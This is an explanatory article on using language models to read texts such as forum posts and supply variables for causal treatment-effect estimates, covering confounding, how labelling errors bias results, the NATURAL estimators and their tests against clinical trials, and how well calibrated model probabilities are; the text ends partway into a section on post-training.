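# Language models as measuring instruments in causal analysis, and how their biases enter treatment-effect estimates

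## What does it mean to measure with a language model in a causal study?

Causal studies usually start from a table with a row for each person and a column for each variable. Much of what happens to people is recorded only in texts such as clinical notes, forum posts, speeches and job adverts, which someone must read before the information can be counted. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, can now do this reading far more cheaply than people can. Measuring with a language model means using its answers about each text as entries in the table, then estimating a causal effect from the table with ordinary statistical methods. Errors in the entries carry over into the estimate and are sometimes greatly enlarged.

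In an invented example, a team wants to compare two migraine drugs, A and B, using 200 posts from a patient forum, each by a different person who took one of the two. Similarly, *End-To-End Causal Effect Estimation from Unstructured Natural Language Data* (Dhawan, Cotta and colleagues, 2024) estimated the effects of drugs from migraine and diabetes forums on Reddit. Each post is a report, the piece of text from which the team reads one person's variables. The variables are the drug (T, which is 1 for A and 0 for B), whether the attacks became rarer (Y, 1 or 0), and whether the migraine was severe before the person started the drug (X).

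### The effect and what hides it

Every patient has two potential outcomes: Y(1), what would happen on drug A, and Y(0), what would happen on drug B. The average treatment effect is the mean difference over all patients, E[Y(1) − Y(0)]. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient, so the effect can't be observed directly, however good the data.

If the team had assigned the drugs by lot, the two groups would be alike on average and the difference in their improvement rates would estimate the effect. On a forum nobody assigned anything. Suppose doctors tend to give A to the severe cases, and the true entries look like this:

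| Migraine before the drug | Took A | Improved on A | Took B | Improved on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| Mild | 20 | 16 (80%) | 80 | 48 (60%) |
| All | 100 | 48 (48%) | 100 | 52 (52%) |

Overall, patients on B did better by 4 percentage points, but A did better by 20 points among both severe and mild cases. Severity is a confounder, a variable that influences both who gets the treatment and how things turn out, and here it reverses the sign of the comparison. Something similar can happen in real data. Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) uses American survey data in which children on a school meal programme had a body mass index 0.53 higher on average than other children. After adjustment for family income, food stamps, insurance and other covariates (characteristics that precede the treatment), the difference was −0.02, statistically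 indistinguishable from zero.

Adjustment of this kind rests on assumptions. Ignorability means that, among patients with the same covariates, the choice of drug is independent of the potential outcomes, so the team must have recorded every confounder that matters. Ding stresses that no data can test this assumption, so it has to be justified by knowledge of the subject. Positivity means that patients of every type had some chance of getting either drug. If no mild case ever took A, the forum would contain no evidence about A in mild cases. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) adds consistency, which means that the outcome we see under a treatment is the potential outcome for that treatment. Consistency fails if "drug A" covers two doses with different effects and the posts do not distinguish them.

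### Two ways to compute it

Outcome imputation predicts, for every patient, the outcome under each drug, and averages the difference:

$$\hat\tau_{OI} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat m(X_i,1) - \hat m(X_i,0)\right]$$

Here n is the number of patients and m̂(x, t) is the estimated improvement rate among patients with severity x who took drug t. The difference is 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 for each of the 100 severe cases and 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 for each of the 100 mild cases, so the average is 0.20.

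The other estimator works through the propensity score, e(x), which is the probability that a patient with covariates x receives the treatment. In the forum data it is 0.8 for severe cases and 0.2 for mild ones. Inverse propensity weighting counts each patient in proportion to one over the probability of the drug that he or she actually took:

$$\hat\tau_{IPW} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i:\,T_i=1} \frac{Y_i}{\hat e(X_i)} \;-\; \sum_{i:\,T_i=0} \frac{Y_i}{1-\hat e(X_i)}\right)$$

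The first sum is over the patients who took A, and the second is over those who took B. Only 20% of mild patients took A, so each of them counts as 1/0.2 = 5 patients. Among severe patients 80% took A, so each counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25. For B the weights are reversed. The improvements on A add up to 32 × 1.25 + 16 × 5 = 120, or 0.60 of the 200 patients, and those on B add up to 4 × 5 + 48 × 1.25 = 80, or 0.40. The difference is again 0.20.

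Outcome imputation and weighting must agree on a table this simple. In practice they give different estimates, because imputation depends on a good model of the outcome, and weighting becomes unstable when some propensity scores are close to 0 or 1. In the school-meal data, the weighting formula above gave −1.52, far from every other estimate. When Ding divided each sum by its total weight instead of by the number of children, the estimate was −0.16.

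### What the text supplies

In the forum study, all three columns come from the posts. Other studies take one column from text and the rest from ordinary records. How the model's errors affect the estimate depends heavily on which column comes from text.

Text can supply the outcome, the treatment or a covariate in a causal study. For the outcome, Feder and colleagues imagine a platform that wants to know whether suspending abusive users for a day or for a week does more to reduce the toxicity of their later posts. For the treatment, Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze (2018), in *Challenges of Using Text Classifiers for Causal Inference*, consider a study of smoking and lung cancer in which smoking status appears only in hospital discharge notes. For a covariate, Keith, Jensen and O'Connor (2020), in *Text and Causal Inference*, give an example in which occupation may affect both smoking and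 life expectancy, and a researcher without employment records tries to infer it from people's social media posts. Their review also describes a study that used the tweets of more than 63,000 students to measure all three: alcohol use, college success and the background to adjust for. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Outcomes* (2026) notes that much existing work uses text for adjustment, or for a step between cause and effect, rather than as the outcome.

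"Text as treatment" often has another meaning, in which the wording itself acts on a reader and the researcher wants the effect of some feature of it. *Text as Data and Causal Inference in Sociology* (Schwitter, Bach and Klamm, 2026) illustrates this with survey experiments. In the drug study, the post is only a record and has no effect on anybody's migraine. Timing also matters, because a covariate has to describe the patient before treatment. A post written after three months on drug A may describe attacks that are mild because of drug A, and adjusting for severity at that point would remove part of the effect the team is looking for.

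### The true value, and who records it

For each column, the team needs a rule that turns a post into an entry. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2022), in *How to make causal inferences using texts*, call this rule the codebook function, whether an expert, a group of assistants or an algorithm applies it. Researchers seldom know the rule before they have seen some of the texts, so Egami and colleagues recommend developing it on one part of the documents and estimating the effect on another. Researchers who do both on the same documents can mistake noise for an effect, or keep redefining the variable until an effect appears.

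Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, define the standard rule for measuring a variable as the procedure the researcher would use if time and money were no constraint, usually careful reading by the researcher or an expert. The variable's true value is what the best available procedure of this sort would record, which may differ from the truth about the patient. If a patient writes that their attacks have halved but a diary would show otherwise, the true value for that post is still "improved", and a more careful reading would not change it. For some concepts, there may be no procedure the researcher would trust even in principle. Ludwig and colleagues regard this as a problem with the concept, which researchers cannot solve by defining the concept as the model's output.

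For most of the history of measuring with text, people read and labelled the texts themselves. Benoit's overview chapter *Text as data* cites a 1952 book as an early example of content analysis, in which human coders sort texts into categories defined by the researcher. In the usual routine, according to *SCALE* (2025), two or more coders write a codebook, then independently label ten or twenty texts, discuss their disagreements and revise the codebook. They repeat this for three to five rounds before coding the whole collection. Word lists, and later classifiers trained on hand-labelled texts, made it practical to analyse large collections, though Grimmer and Stewart (2013) warned in *Text as Data* that such methods are no substitute for careful thought. The better classifiers required programming and some knowledge of deep learning, but *Navigating the Risks of Using Large Language Models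 for Text Annotation* (2025) credits prompted models with removing that barrier. A researcher now writes the codebook as an instruction in plain language, perhaps with some examples. According to *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026), attention in the field has moved from training classifiers to this kind of prompting.

The model can answer with a label, which is a single value such as "improved" or "not improved", or with a model conditional, which is the probability it gives to each possible value after reading the post, say 0.6 for "improved" and 0.4 for "not improved". If ten posts each get those probabilities, labeling them would record ten improvements, while adding up the probabilities would give six. Six is the better count if such posts turn out to describe an improvement 60% of the time. With three yes-or-no variables, the model can spread its probability over all eight combinations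 of drug, severity and outcome, and Dhawan and colleagues built estimators that use such probabilities instead of a table of labels. Most studies use labels, and their errors are the simplest to describe.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Suppose a model labels the outcome in the 200 posts, and a careful reader would find improvement in 100 of them. The model's sensitivity is the share of those 100 that it labels "improved", and its false-positive rate is the share of the other 100 that it labels "improved". Its precision is the share of the posts it labels "improved" that really describe an improvement. Accuracy, the most commonly quoted figure, is the share of all its labels that are right.

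Now let the model make exactly 20 mistakes, so that its accuracy is 90%, and let the team record drug and severity perfectly. The estimated effect depends on where the mistakes fall:

| The 20 mistakes | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Precision | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 improvements missed and 10 wrongly recorded, cancelling within every group | 90% | 10% | 90% | +20 points |
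| 20 improvements missed, all on drug A (16 severe cases, 4 mild) | 80% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| 20 improvements wrongly recorded, all on drug A (16 severe cases, 4 mild) | 100% | 20% | 83% | +40 points |

A model with perfect precision can thus erase the estimated effect. In the last two rows the error is differential, meaning that its rate depends on another variable in the analysis, here the drug. The model in the second row detects only 28 of the 48 patients who improved on A but all 52 who improved on B. This can happen if, for example, A causes nausea. Posts about A will then contain many complaints, and a model may well mistake a complaint for a sign that the treatment failed.

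Errors in labelling the outcome bias the estimate even when they occur at the same rate in every group. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, the estimate would on average be 16 points instead of 20. This shrinkage towards zero is called attenuation. Errors in the other columns have different effects. If the model recorded severity at random, the estimate would stay near the misleading −4 of the raw comparison, even if it labelled drug and outcome perfectly.

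In 2018, Wood-Doughty and colleagues warned that researchers cannot treat the output of simple classifiers as ground truth, and that error rates may vary with the confounder and the outcome. Ludwig and colleagues reach the same conclusion for language models used in regressions, where the bias depends on how the errors relate to the other variables in each regression. Changing the model or the prompt's wording can therefore change the finding. Overall accuracy also doesn't show how performance differs between categories. One early test cited in *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) found ChatGPT about 80% accurate at detecting hateful, offensive and toxic content, but more consistent on harmless posts than on harmful ones.

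To learn where the errors fall, the team needs a validation sample, which is a subset of the posts, drawn with known probabilities, for which it also records the true value. The known probabilities allow the checked posts to represent the unchecked ones. Posts that somebody happened to check cannot replace this sample, and neither can a published benchmark score from other texts. The sample must also be large enough to give precise estimates of the model's errors. If the team checks 40 of its 200 posts, about ten of them will be improvements on drug A, which is enough to estimate the model's sensitivity for that drug only to within about 30 percentage points either way. The recorded values must also be accurate. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) use such samples to correct estimates in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. They note that their method, like any that relies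 on expert labels, can be sensitive to errors in those labels, and that accurate labels may not be feasible in some settings.

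## How can an effect be computed from the probabilities a model assigns?

In 2024, Dhawan and colleagues presented NATURAL (natural language analysis to understand real effects) at NeurIPS. It is a family of estimators for researchers who have no hand-labelled posts on which to train a classifier. A language model reads each post and assigns a probability to each combination of covariates, drug and outcome. The estimators use these probabilities in the weighting and imputation formulas in place of labelled data.

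### Two assumptions about the posts

Ignorability and positivity must still hold, so researchers still have to choose the right covariates. NATURAL adds two assumptions about the text. Each patient has covariates X, a drug T, an outcome Y and a report R, and the researchers see only the reports. The first assumption is that these reports are an independent random sample from the population whose treatment effect the researchers want to estimate. A forum meets this condition if the people who post resemble the patients in that population and their decision to post does not depend on how the treatment went.

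The team also assumes that it can compute the true probability of each combination given the report, P(X = x, T = t, Y = y | R = r). For example, if 60 of a hundred patients who wrote exactly the same post took drug A and improved, the true probability of that combination is 0.60. It is also enough to be able to draw covariates at random from their true distribution given the report and then compute the probabilities of drug and outcome.

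How hard this assumption is to meet depends on how much the posts state. If a post gives the severity, the drug and the outcome in plain words, one combination has probability 1, and any competent model will identify it. If a post is empty, the true probabilities are those of the whole population. In the migraine forum from the previous section, 16% of all patients were severe cases who improved on A and 8% were mild cases who improved on A. For B the figures were 2% and 24%. A model that assigned these probabilities to empty posts would give the correct effect, 0.16/0.8 + 0.08/0.2 − 0.02/0.2 − 0.24/0.8 = 0.20, but it would need the study's results in advance. Real posts lie between these extremes, and the less they state, the more the estimate depends on what the model learned in training. Dhawan and colleagues concede that a formal test of whether a model meets the assumption is nearly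 impossible.

### Deriving the estimator

The derivation starts from the weighting formula of the previous section, written as an average over the whole population:

$$\tau = E\left[\frac{TY}{e(X)} - \frac{(1-T)Y}{1-e(X)}\right]$$

By the law of total expectation, an average over a population equals the average of its group averages, provided that each group counts in proportion to its size. Here the groups consist of people who wrote the same report:

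$$\tau = E_R\left[\,E\left[\frac{TY}{e(X)} - \frac{(1-T)Y}{1-e(X)}\;\middle|\;R\right]\right]$$

The inner average requires only the probabilities of the combinations given the report, and the model supplies those. For the outer average, the team uses the n reports it has collected. The result is the estimator that Dhawan and colleagues call NATURAL Full:

$$\hat\tau_{Full} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{x,t,y} P(x,t,y\mid R_i)\left[\frac{ty}{\hat e(x)} - \frac{(1-t)y}{1-\hat e(x)}\right]$$

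They also show that outcome imputation leads to the same formula.

Suppose a post makes clear that the migraine was severe, but the writer has tried several things and is vague about which drug he or she means and how well it worked. Among severe cases the propensity score is 0.8. The post then enters the sum like this:

| What the post may describe | Probability | Multiplier | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
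| Took A, improved | 0.60 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | +0.75 |
| Took A, did not improve | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Took B, improved | 0.10 | −1/0.2 = −5 | −0.50 |
| Took B, did not improve | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | +0.25 |

The 0.25 is one term in an average over all posts, not the effect of drug A on this patient. Single terms can be far above 1 or below −1. If the team had used the most likely label, "took A, improved", the post would have contributed 1.25.

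The small probabilities have a large influence. Few severe patients took B, so each counts five times, and a 10% chance of "took B, improved" cancels two thirds of what the 60% chance of "took A, improved" adds. If the model had given 0.15 to "took B, improved" and 0.05 to "took B, did not improve", the contribution would have been zero. The method therefore needs accurate low probabilities as well as a correct most likely outcome. The next section examines whether models provide them.

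The propensity score of 0.8 is also easy to misread. It does not describe how likely this writer is to have taken A, given the post. It is the share of all severe patients who took A, and NATURAL estimates it from the same model output. For each covariate profile x, the team adds up the probabilities of treatment A over the posts with that profile and divides by the number of such posts:

$$\hat e(x) = \frac{\sum_i P(T=1\mid R_i, X_i)\,\mathbb{1}(X_i = x)}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}(X_i = x)}$$

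The symbol 𝟙(X_i = x) is 1 when post i has profile x and 0 otherwise. A mistake about the drug therefore affects the estimate in two ways, through the post's own contribution and through the weights of every post with the same profile.

### Four versions of the estimator

NATURAL Full goes through every combination of covariates, treatment and outcome for each post. One of the diabetes studies below uses six covariates with two categories each, which makes 64 covariate profiles. With two drugs and two outcomes, there are 256 combinations per post. The other versions reduce the computation by drawing some variables at random from the model's distribution.

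NATURAL IPW draws one covariate profile for each post and keeps probabilities for the drug and the outcome. A single draw per post suffices because, if the model's distribution is right, the pairs of post and profile are themselves a random sample from the population. Only four combinations per post remain:

$$\hat\tau_{N\text{-}IPW} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t,y} P(t,y\mid R_i,X_i)\left[\frac{ty}{\hat e(X_i)} - \frac{(1-t)y}{1-\hat e(X_i)}\right]$$

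The outcome-imputation version, NATURAL OI, draws both the drug and the covariates and keeps a probability only for the outcome. It estimates the improvement rate for profile x on drug t by averaging P(Y = 1 | R, X, T) over the posts whose draws were x and t. It then averages the difference between the two drugs' estimated rates over all posts, as in ordinary outcome imputation.

NATURAL Monte Carlo samples all three variables for each post, so each one becomes a row in an ordinary table. The team can then apply either standard estimator to that table.

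Values drawn at random from the model's probabilities match those probabilities on average over many posts, unlike labels that take the most likely value. The draws add noise, since another set would give a somewhat different table.

### From 577,733 posts to 1,265

Dhawan and colleagues worked out the procedure on a comparison of semaglutide (sold as Ozempic and Wegovy) with tirzepatide (Mounjaro), two diabetes drugs that also reduce weight. The outcome was whether a person lost at least 5% of their starting weight. Most of the work consisted of finding usable posts:

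| Step | Tool | Posts and comments left |
|---|---|---|
| Download nine Reddit forums, up to December 2022 | Public archive | 577,733 |
| Remove deleted, very short and automated entries | Fixed rules | 380,276 |
| Keep those that mention a drug and weight or blood sugar | Keyword lists | 50,654 |
| Keep those relevant to the question | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21,229 |
| Keep those from which both drug and outcome can be worked out | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4,619 |
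| Drop those that conflict with the trial's entry criteria | Language model | 1,265 |

The last step matters because the team wanted to compare its result with a clinical trial that admitted only certain patients. They had to have type 2 diabetes with a blood-sugar measure in a set range, take metformin (a common diabetes drug) and have a body mass index of at least 25. When the team kept only posts that explicitly met every criterion, very few remained, because few people write all of that in a forum post. When it enforced only some of the criteria, the estimate depended on which ones, and the team found no general principle for choosing them. So it kept every post that did not contradict a criterion, accepting "unknown" as an answer.

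The model then supplied plausible values for details the posts left out, such as the writer's age or sex. A new prompt described a patient who met the entry criteria, included the post and required a complete profile with no "unknown" answers. The team split each numerical covariate into two categories with roughly equal numbers of posts, for example at age 45.

The team took the probabilities of drug and outcome from Llama 2 70B, an openly available model from Meta. The prompt contained the post, the covariates as questions already answered, and two multiple-choice questions, one about the drug and one about the 5% weight loss. For each of the four pairs of answers, the team recorded the log-probability, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to those exact words. If the four values are −1.20, −2.30, −2.99 and −2.99, exponentiating them gives 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. These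 add up to only 0.50 because the model also gives some probability to other wordings. Dividing each by the total gives 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, the numbers in the worked example. Renormalising in this way assumes that the missing half carries no information about the answer.

Finally, Llama 2 estimated the probability that each post's writer met all the entry criteria, and the team weighted each post by that probability. The team also ran the method without these weights, which required assuming, among other things, that for writers whose known details fit the criteria, whether the unknown details also fit is unrelated to the rest of the post.

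The covariate list includes the number of days the person took the drug, which is a weakness because duration is not a pre-treatment characteristic. Dhawan and colleagues added it because people often report it and it probably influences the outcome. The problem is worse in the two migraine studies below, where the outcome is stopping the drug because of side effects. Someone who stops for that reason after three weeks has a short duration because of the outcome, so adjusting for duration can distort the comparison.

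### Synthetic posts with a known answer

Dhawan and colleagues tested NATURAL on six datasets and generated the posts for two of them, using data from public randomized marketing experiments. In Hillstrom, a retailer emailed some customers and recorded who visited its website. In Retail Hero, a shop sent text messages and recorded purchases. The team introduced confounding by keeping customers with a probability that depended on one covariate, which was whether the customer was new in Hillstrom and the customer's age in Retail Hero. They deleted some covariates at random and had a language model write up each customer's data as a social media post in the style of an assigned personality.

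The table below gives the average estimate in percentage points and, in brackets, the root-mean-square error, which measures the typical distance from the true effect. "Uncorrected" estimates are not adjusted for confounding.

| Method | Hillstrom (true effect 6.09) | Retail Hero (true effect 3.32) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 1.86 (4.28) | 0.26 (3.08) |
| NATURAL Full | 4.26 (2.02) | 1.86 (2.08) |
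| NATURAL OI | 4.58 (1.62) | 2.99 (1.72) |
| NATURAL Monte Carlo, weighting | 4.81 (1.51) | 1.85 (2.49) |
| NATURAL IPW | 5.23 (1.32) | 3.83 (1.39) |
| Trained classifier on word counts | 7.57 (2.23) | 2.61 (2.42) |
| Weighting with the original table | 6.38 (0.39) | 3.09 (0.30) |

NATURAL IPW had the smallest error of the methods that worked from text, including classifiers trained on labels. But reading the data from posts added error. NATURAL IPW's error was three to five times that of ordinary weighting on the original table, and in Retail Hero it was about 40% of the effect itself. The Full version did worse in both datasets, although it discards nothing. This is probably because the IPW version took its covariates from GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger model than Llama 2.

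As the number of posts grew from 32 to 1,024, the estimated distribution of covariates, treatment and outcome and the estimated effect both came steadily closer to their true values. Real forums are harder because these posts were generated with an instruction to describe the data accurately, which people on Reddit don't have.

### Comparison with clinical trials

The other four datasets came from real Reddit posts, and for each the team took a randomised trial's result as the correct answer. Two concern weight loss on diabetes drugs, and two concern the share of patients who stopped a migraine-prevention drug because of side effects. A positive number in the table means a higher share on the second drug named. The headline figures come from the project page of Dhawan and colleagues, and the next three columns show each version's estimates without the weights for the entry criteria.

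| Comparison | Trial | Headline | IPW | OI | Monte Carlo, weighting | Uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semaglutide and tirzepatide, lost 5% or more | 10.11 | 9.06 | 8.83 | 4.36 | 5.23 | −33.56 |
| Semaglutide and liraglutide, lost 10% or more | −14.70 | −16.57 | −12.21 | −15.90 | −7.43 | −83.57 |
| Erenumab and topiramate, stopped the drug | 28.30 | 29.05 | 27.90 | 31.21 | 25.29 | 29.07 |
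| OnabotulinumtoxinA and topiramate, stopped the drug | 41.00 | 42.53 | 42.60 | 44.91 | 46.23 | 21.55 |

Dhawan and colleagues conclude that their predictions fall within 3 percentage points of the trial results, and that the work took a few days and a few hundred dollars of computing. All the NATURAL estimates have the right sign, and the adjustment made a very large difference in three comparisons.

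The first comparison is not a fair test because the team developed the method on it, choosing the filtering strategy, prompt wording and covariate cut-points knowing the trial's result. The team then fixed these choices for the other three comparisons, which were held out.

The headline row also uses the best version for each comparison, which a researcher could not identify without a trial. For semaglutide and liraglutide, the versions' estimates range from −7.43 to −15.90. But a researcher who had committed to NATURAL IPW beforehand would have missed the four trial results by 1.3, 2.5, 0.4 and 1.6 points, so this objection is weaker than it looks.

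For erenumab and topiramate, the uncorrected estimate was 29.07, practically the same as the headline figure of 29.05. From this agreement we can conclude that the posts contained the right information about who stopped which drug, but not whether the adjustment works. Dhawan and colleagues list a root-mean-square error of 2.87 for the uncorrected estimate, which obscures the agreement, but the average and spread they report for it imply an error of about 0.9.

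The trials are also imprecise benchmarks. *Erenumab versus topiramate for the prevention of migraine* reports that 388 patients in each group of that trial entered the analysis. With groups of that size, the 28.3-point difference is uncertain by roughly 5 or 6 points either way from chance alone. Even a method that recovered the true effect exactly would usually miss the trial's figure by more than 0.75 points. So the trials can reveal a large error, but they cannot show which of two estimates a point or two apart is better.

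In the onabotulinumtoxinA trial, 72 of 142 patients on topiramate withdrew mainly because of side effects, compared with 5 of 140 on onabotulinumtoxinA. That is a difference of 47 percentage points, while the benchmark is 41. The headline estimate of 42.53 is close to the benchmark but more than 4 points below 47, so its accuracy for this drug pair depends on how one counts withdrawals.

The people who wrote the posts also differed from the trial's patients. The team's cut-points for erenumab and topiramate imply that about half of the writers were 32 or younger, had six or fewer migraine days a month, and had taken the drug for 30 days or less. The trial's patients averaged 40.7 years of age and 10.4 migraine days a month, and were followed for 24 weeks. Either the difference in tolerability between these drugs varies little between groups, or some of the agreement is due to chance.

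The models may also have learned the trials' results during training. All four trials were published by 2022, before the release of GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2. The filter limits this risk, because every remaining post contains enough information to work out the drug and the outcome. The risk is greater for the covariates that the models guess. A comparison with trials that ended after the models were trained would settle the question.

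### Which steps matter

On the semaglutide and tirzepatide data, Dhawan and colleagues removed parts of the procedure one at a time. The error rose when they skipped the filter for entry criteria and when they replaced the model's guesses for unknown covariates with values drawn uniformly at random. The guesses therefore carry information about the people who wrote the posts. Estimates also improved with larger versions of Llama 2 and with more posts.

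They also checked the propensity scores by comparing the two groups' covariates after weighting. If the scores are correct, the weighted groups should be similar on every covariate, since a drug cannot change, for example, a person's age. With scores from Llama 2 70B, the differences were close to zero and much smaller than with uniform scores. This check covers only the listed covariates, using the values the model extracted or guessed.

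The team calculated how strong confounders that are not on the list would have to be to overturn the result. Suppose that, among patients with the same covariates, those who took tirzepatide would have succeeded more often than the others on either drug, perhaps because they were more motivated. If their success rate would have been 10% higher in relative terms (say 44% instead of 40%), the estimate falls from 9.45 to 1.97 points. If it would have been 15% higher (46% instead of 40%), the estimate becomes −1.40, which favors semaglutide. Dhawan and colleagues describe the estimate as robust to large degrees of unobserved confounding, but a gap between 40% and 46% does not seem large for people who chose their own drug, or whose doctors chose it for them. The liraglutide and onabotulinumtoxinA results are more robust, since only a hidden confounder stronger than all the recorded ones could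 explain them away.

### People who do not post

Even perfect probabilities cannot correct for missing posts. In the migraine forum, drug A was better than drug B by 20 points among all 200 patients. Suppose that everyone who took A writes a post, as does everyone who improved on B, but only one in four of those who did not improve on B does. The improvement rate on B in the posts is then 50% instead of 20% among severe cases, and 86% instead of 60% among mild cases. A reader who recorded every post correctly and adjusted for severity would find that A was worse by 8 points.

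Dhawan and colleagues list this problem, known as selection bias, among the limits of their method. To reduce it in the real studies, they chose pairs of similar drugs, expecting people to report their experiences with each about equally often. This helps but does not remove the bias. If only one in four of the disappointed patients posts, whichever drug they took, the migraine forum gives +14 points, which has the right sign but is too small. Dhawan and colleagues take the match with the trials as a sign that reporting rates were roughly equal in their data. That inference holds only for those drugs, and only as far as the match is convincing.

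Patients raised the same worry when forestglip (2024) shared *NATURAL* on a health research forum. One member pointed out that organised campaigns can fill social media with recovery stories, and that people may be ashamed to admit that a treatment did nothing for them. Another expected the method to lose its value once people learned to manipulate it. forestglip replied that it could still suggest treatments worth a proper trial, even if nine out of ten suggestions were wrong. Dhawan and colleagues similarly propose using it to rank candidate experiments, and running a trial to confirm any result before a high-stakes decision. They also rule out outcomes that patients cannot observe themselves, such as those that need an expensive test.

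### Later work

In their slides, Dhawan and colleagues list as open questions how robust NATURAL is to its assumptions and how well it performs at larger scale and in fields such as social science. Work from 2025 and 2026 has taken up parts of the approach. NATURAL's filter and weights both require a model to judge from a post whether its writer would qualify for a trial. *Smart Trial* (2025) built a benchmark for that judgement from Reddit posts matched to a colon cancer study and a prostate cancer study, and tested seven models on it with five prompting methods.

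Other researchers give the language model a smaller role. *LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding* (2025) adjusts for the true confounders and uses the model only to generate substitute text. *Uncertainty-Guided LLM Semantic Augmentation for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) groups NATURAL with methods that use language models to process text or to predict causal quantities. Its own method starts from an ordinary table of covariates and uses the model only to enrich the rows on which the estimator is least certain. *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings* (2026) cites NATURAL and addresses hospital quality improvement, where the outcome is the timing of an event.

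*Integrating Unstructured Text into Causal Inference* (2026) comes closest to an independent check. It compares effects on the rate of product complaints estimated from text with those estimated from numerical records of the same cases. The language model predicted individual outcomes less well than the best method for numerical data. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual outcomes in the treated group and 0.58 in the control group, against 0.75 and 0.70 for that method. The estimated effects were nevertheless comparable, and the rankings of product groups by how much the complaint rate fell were consistent. Both estimates are observational, so a confounder missing from both the texts and the numbers would bias them in the same way.

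## Are the probabilities a model gives the right ones?

NATURAL uses the model's probabilities directly in its estimator, so any error in them that does not average out ends up in the estimated effect. The usual test is calibration, which checks whether the probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, among posts that a model gives a 0.6 probability of "improved", 60% should describe an improvement. Before running the test, a researcher has to choose how to get the model's probabilities, because the three common methods often disagree.

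### Three ways to get a probability

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and compute a probability for every possible next token before choosing one. The probability of an answer is therefore available without asking the model a further question, and Dhawan and colleagues used it for the drug and the outcome. Companies that sell access to their models often withhold these probabilities. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tested 19 language models on 18 social-science labelling tasks, and none of the services used returned usable token probabilities.

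Repeated sampling works with any model. The researcher asks the same question several times and uses the share of runs that gave each answer as that answer's probability. Four runs can produce only the probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and finer steps require more runs.

Asking the model to state a probability takes less computation, but models use few distinct values. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) compares all three methods. In that comparison, the openly available model Qwen3-32B stated only eight different values across a collection of film-review sentences, and more than half of its answers were exactly 95%.

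Rounding like this matters in a weighting estimator. Suppose a patient with severe migraine writes a post in the forum that supports a 99% probability of "took A, improved" and a 1% probability of "took B, improved". With a propensity score of 0.8, the post should contribute 0.99 × 1.25 − 0.01 × 5 = 1.19. If the model gives 95% and 5% instead, the post contributes 0.94.

Token probabilities have a different weakness in that they depend on the words around the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) measured the token probabilities of answers that five open models had already given to quiz questions, placing each answer in different contexts. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and question set, this difference in context alone changed whether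 token probabilities or stated numbers were better calibrated. Dividing each option's probability by the total, as Dhawan and colleagues do, may remove part of such a shift, but not necessarily all of it, because the context also changed which answers looked more certain than others.

### How well calibrated current models are

The usual summary is the expected calibration error. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by stated probability, measures the gap in each bin between the average probability and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Zero is perfect, and 0.2 means the probabilities are off by 20 percentage points on average.

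Ibrahim and Zaki asked each model for a label and a confidence from 0 to 100. Three Anthropic models did best, with median calibration errors over 15 tasks of 0.066 (Claude Opus 5), 0.073 (Claude Fable 5.1) and 0.075 (Claude Sonnet 5). The other sixteen ranged from 0.167 to 0.333. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did worst. On the typical task, it was at least 90% confident about 86% of the items and right on 64% of those. Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for every label instead of text, had a median error of 0.157. But on a task about empathy in peer-support conversations, it was at least 90% confident about 78% of the items and right on only 38% of those. On a task about Indian English dialect, where Ibrahim and Zaki had expected it to do badly, its error was 0.063, the lowest of all the models. Good calibration on one variable is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on another.

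Calibration seems worse for scores on a continuous scale. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) had eight models rate texts on 14 constructs such as politeness and formality, and counted a rating as correct if it fell within a set distance of the human one. The stated confidence of the four models accessed through commercial services was off by 0.34 to 0.52 on average. Token probabilities from small open models had smaller errors, as low as 0.18, but those models' ratings agreed less with human ratings.

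Researchers often use a model's confidence scores to discard labels the model is unsure about. Wang and colleagues tried this on minutes of the US central bank's rate-setting committee, estimating how the committee's stance moved with inflation. The slope was 0.0855 with human labels and 0.0477 with labels from GPT-5-nano. When they kept only the sentences with a confidence above 90, it fell to 0.0261. The exact figures mean little because this is one regression on 37 documents, but the filter moved the estimate further from the one based on human labels.

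Calibration error can also make the wrong method look best. Merdjanovska and colleagues included random numbers in their comparison, and these had a lower error (0.223) than plainly stated numbers (0.235), token probabilities (0.283) or four repeated samples (0.296), even though random numbers contain no information about which answers are right. A low error is therefore useful only if the probabilities also separate the likely cases from the unlikely ones.

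### What post-training does

Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. This makes the model more useful but usually worse calibrated.

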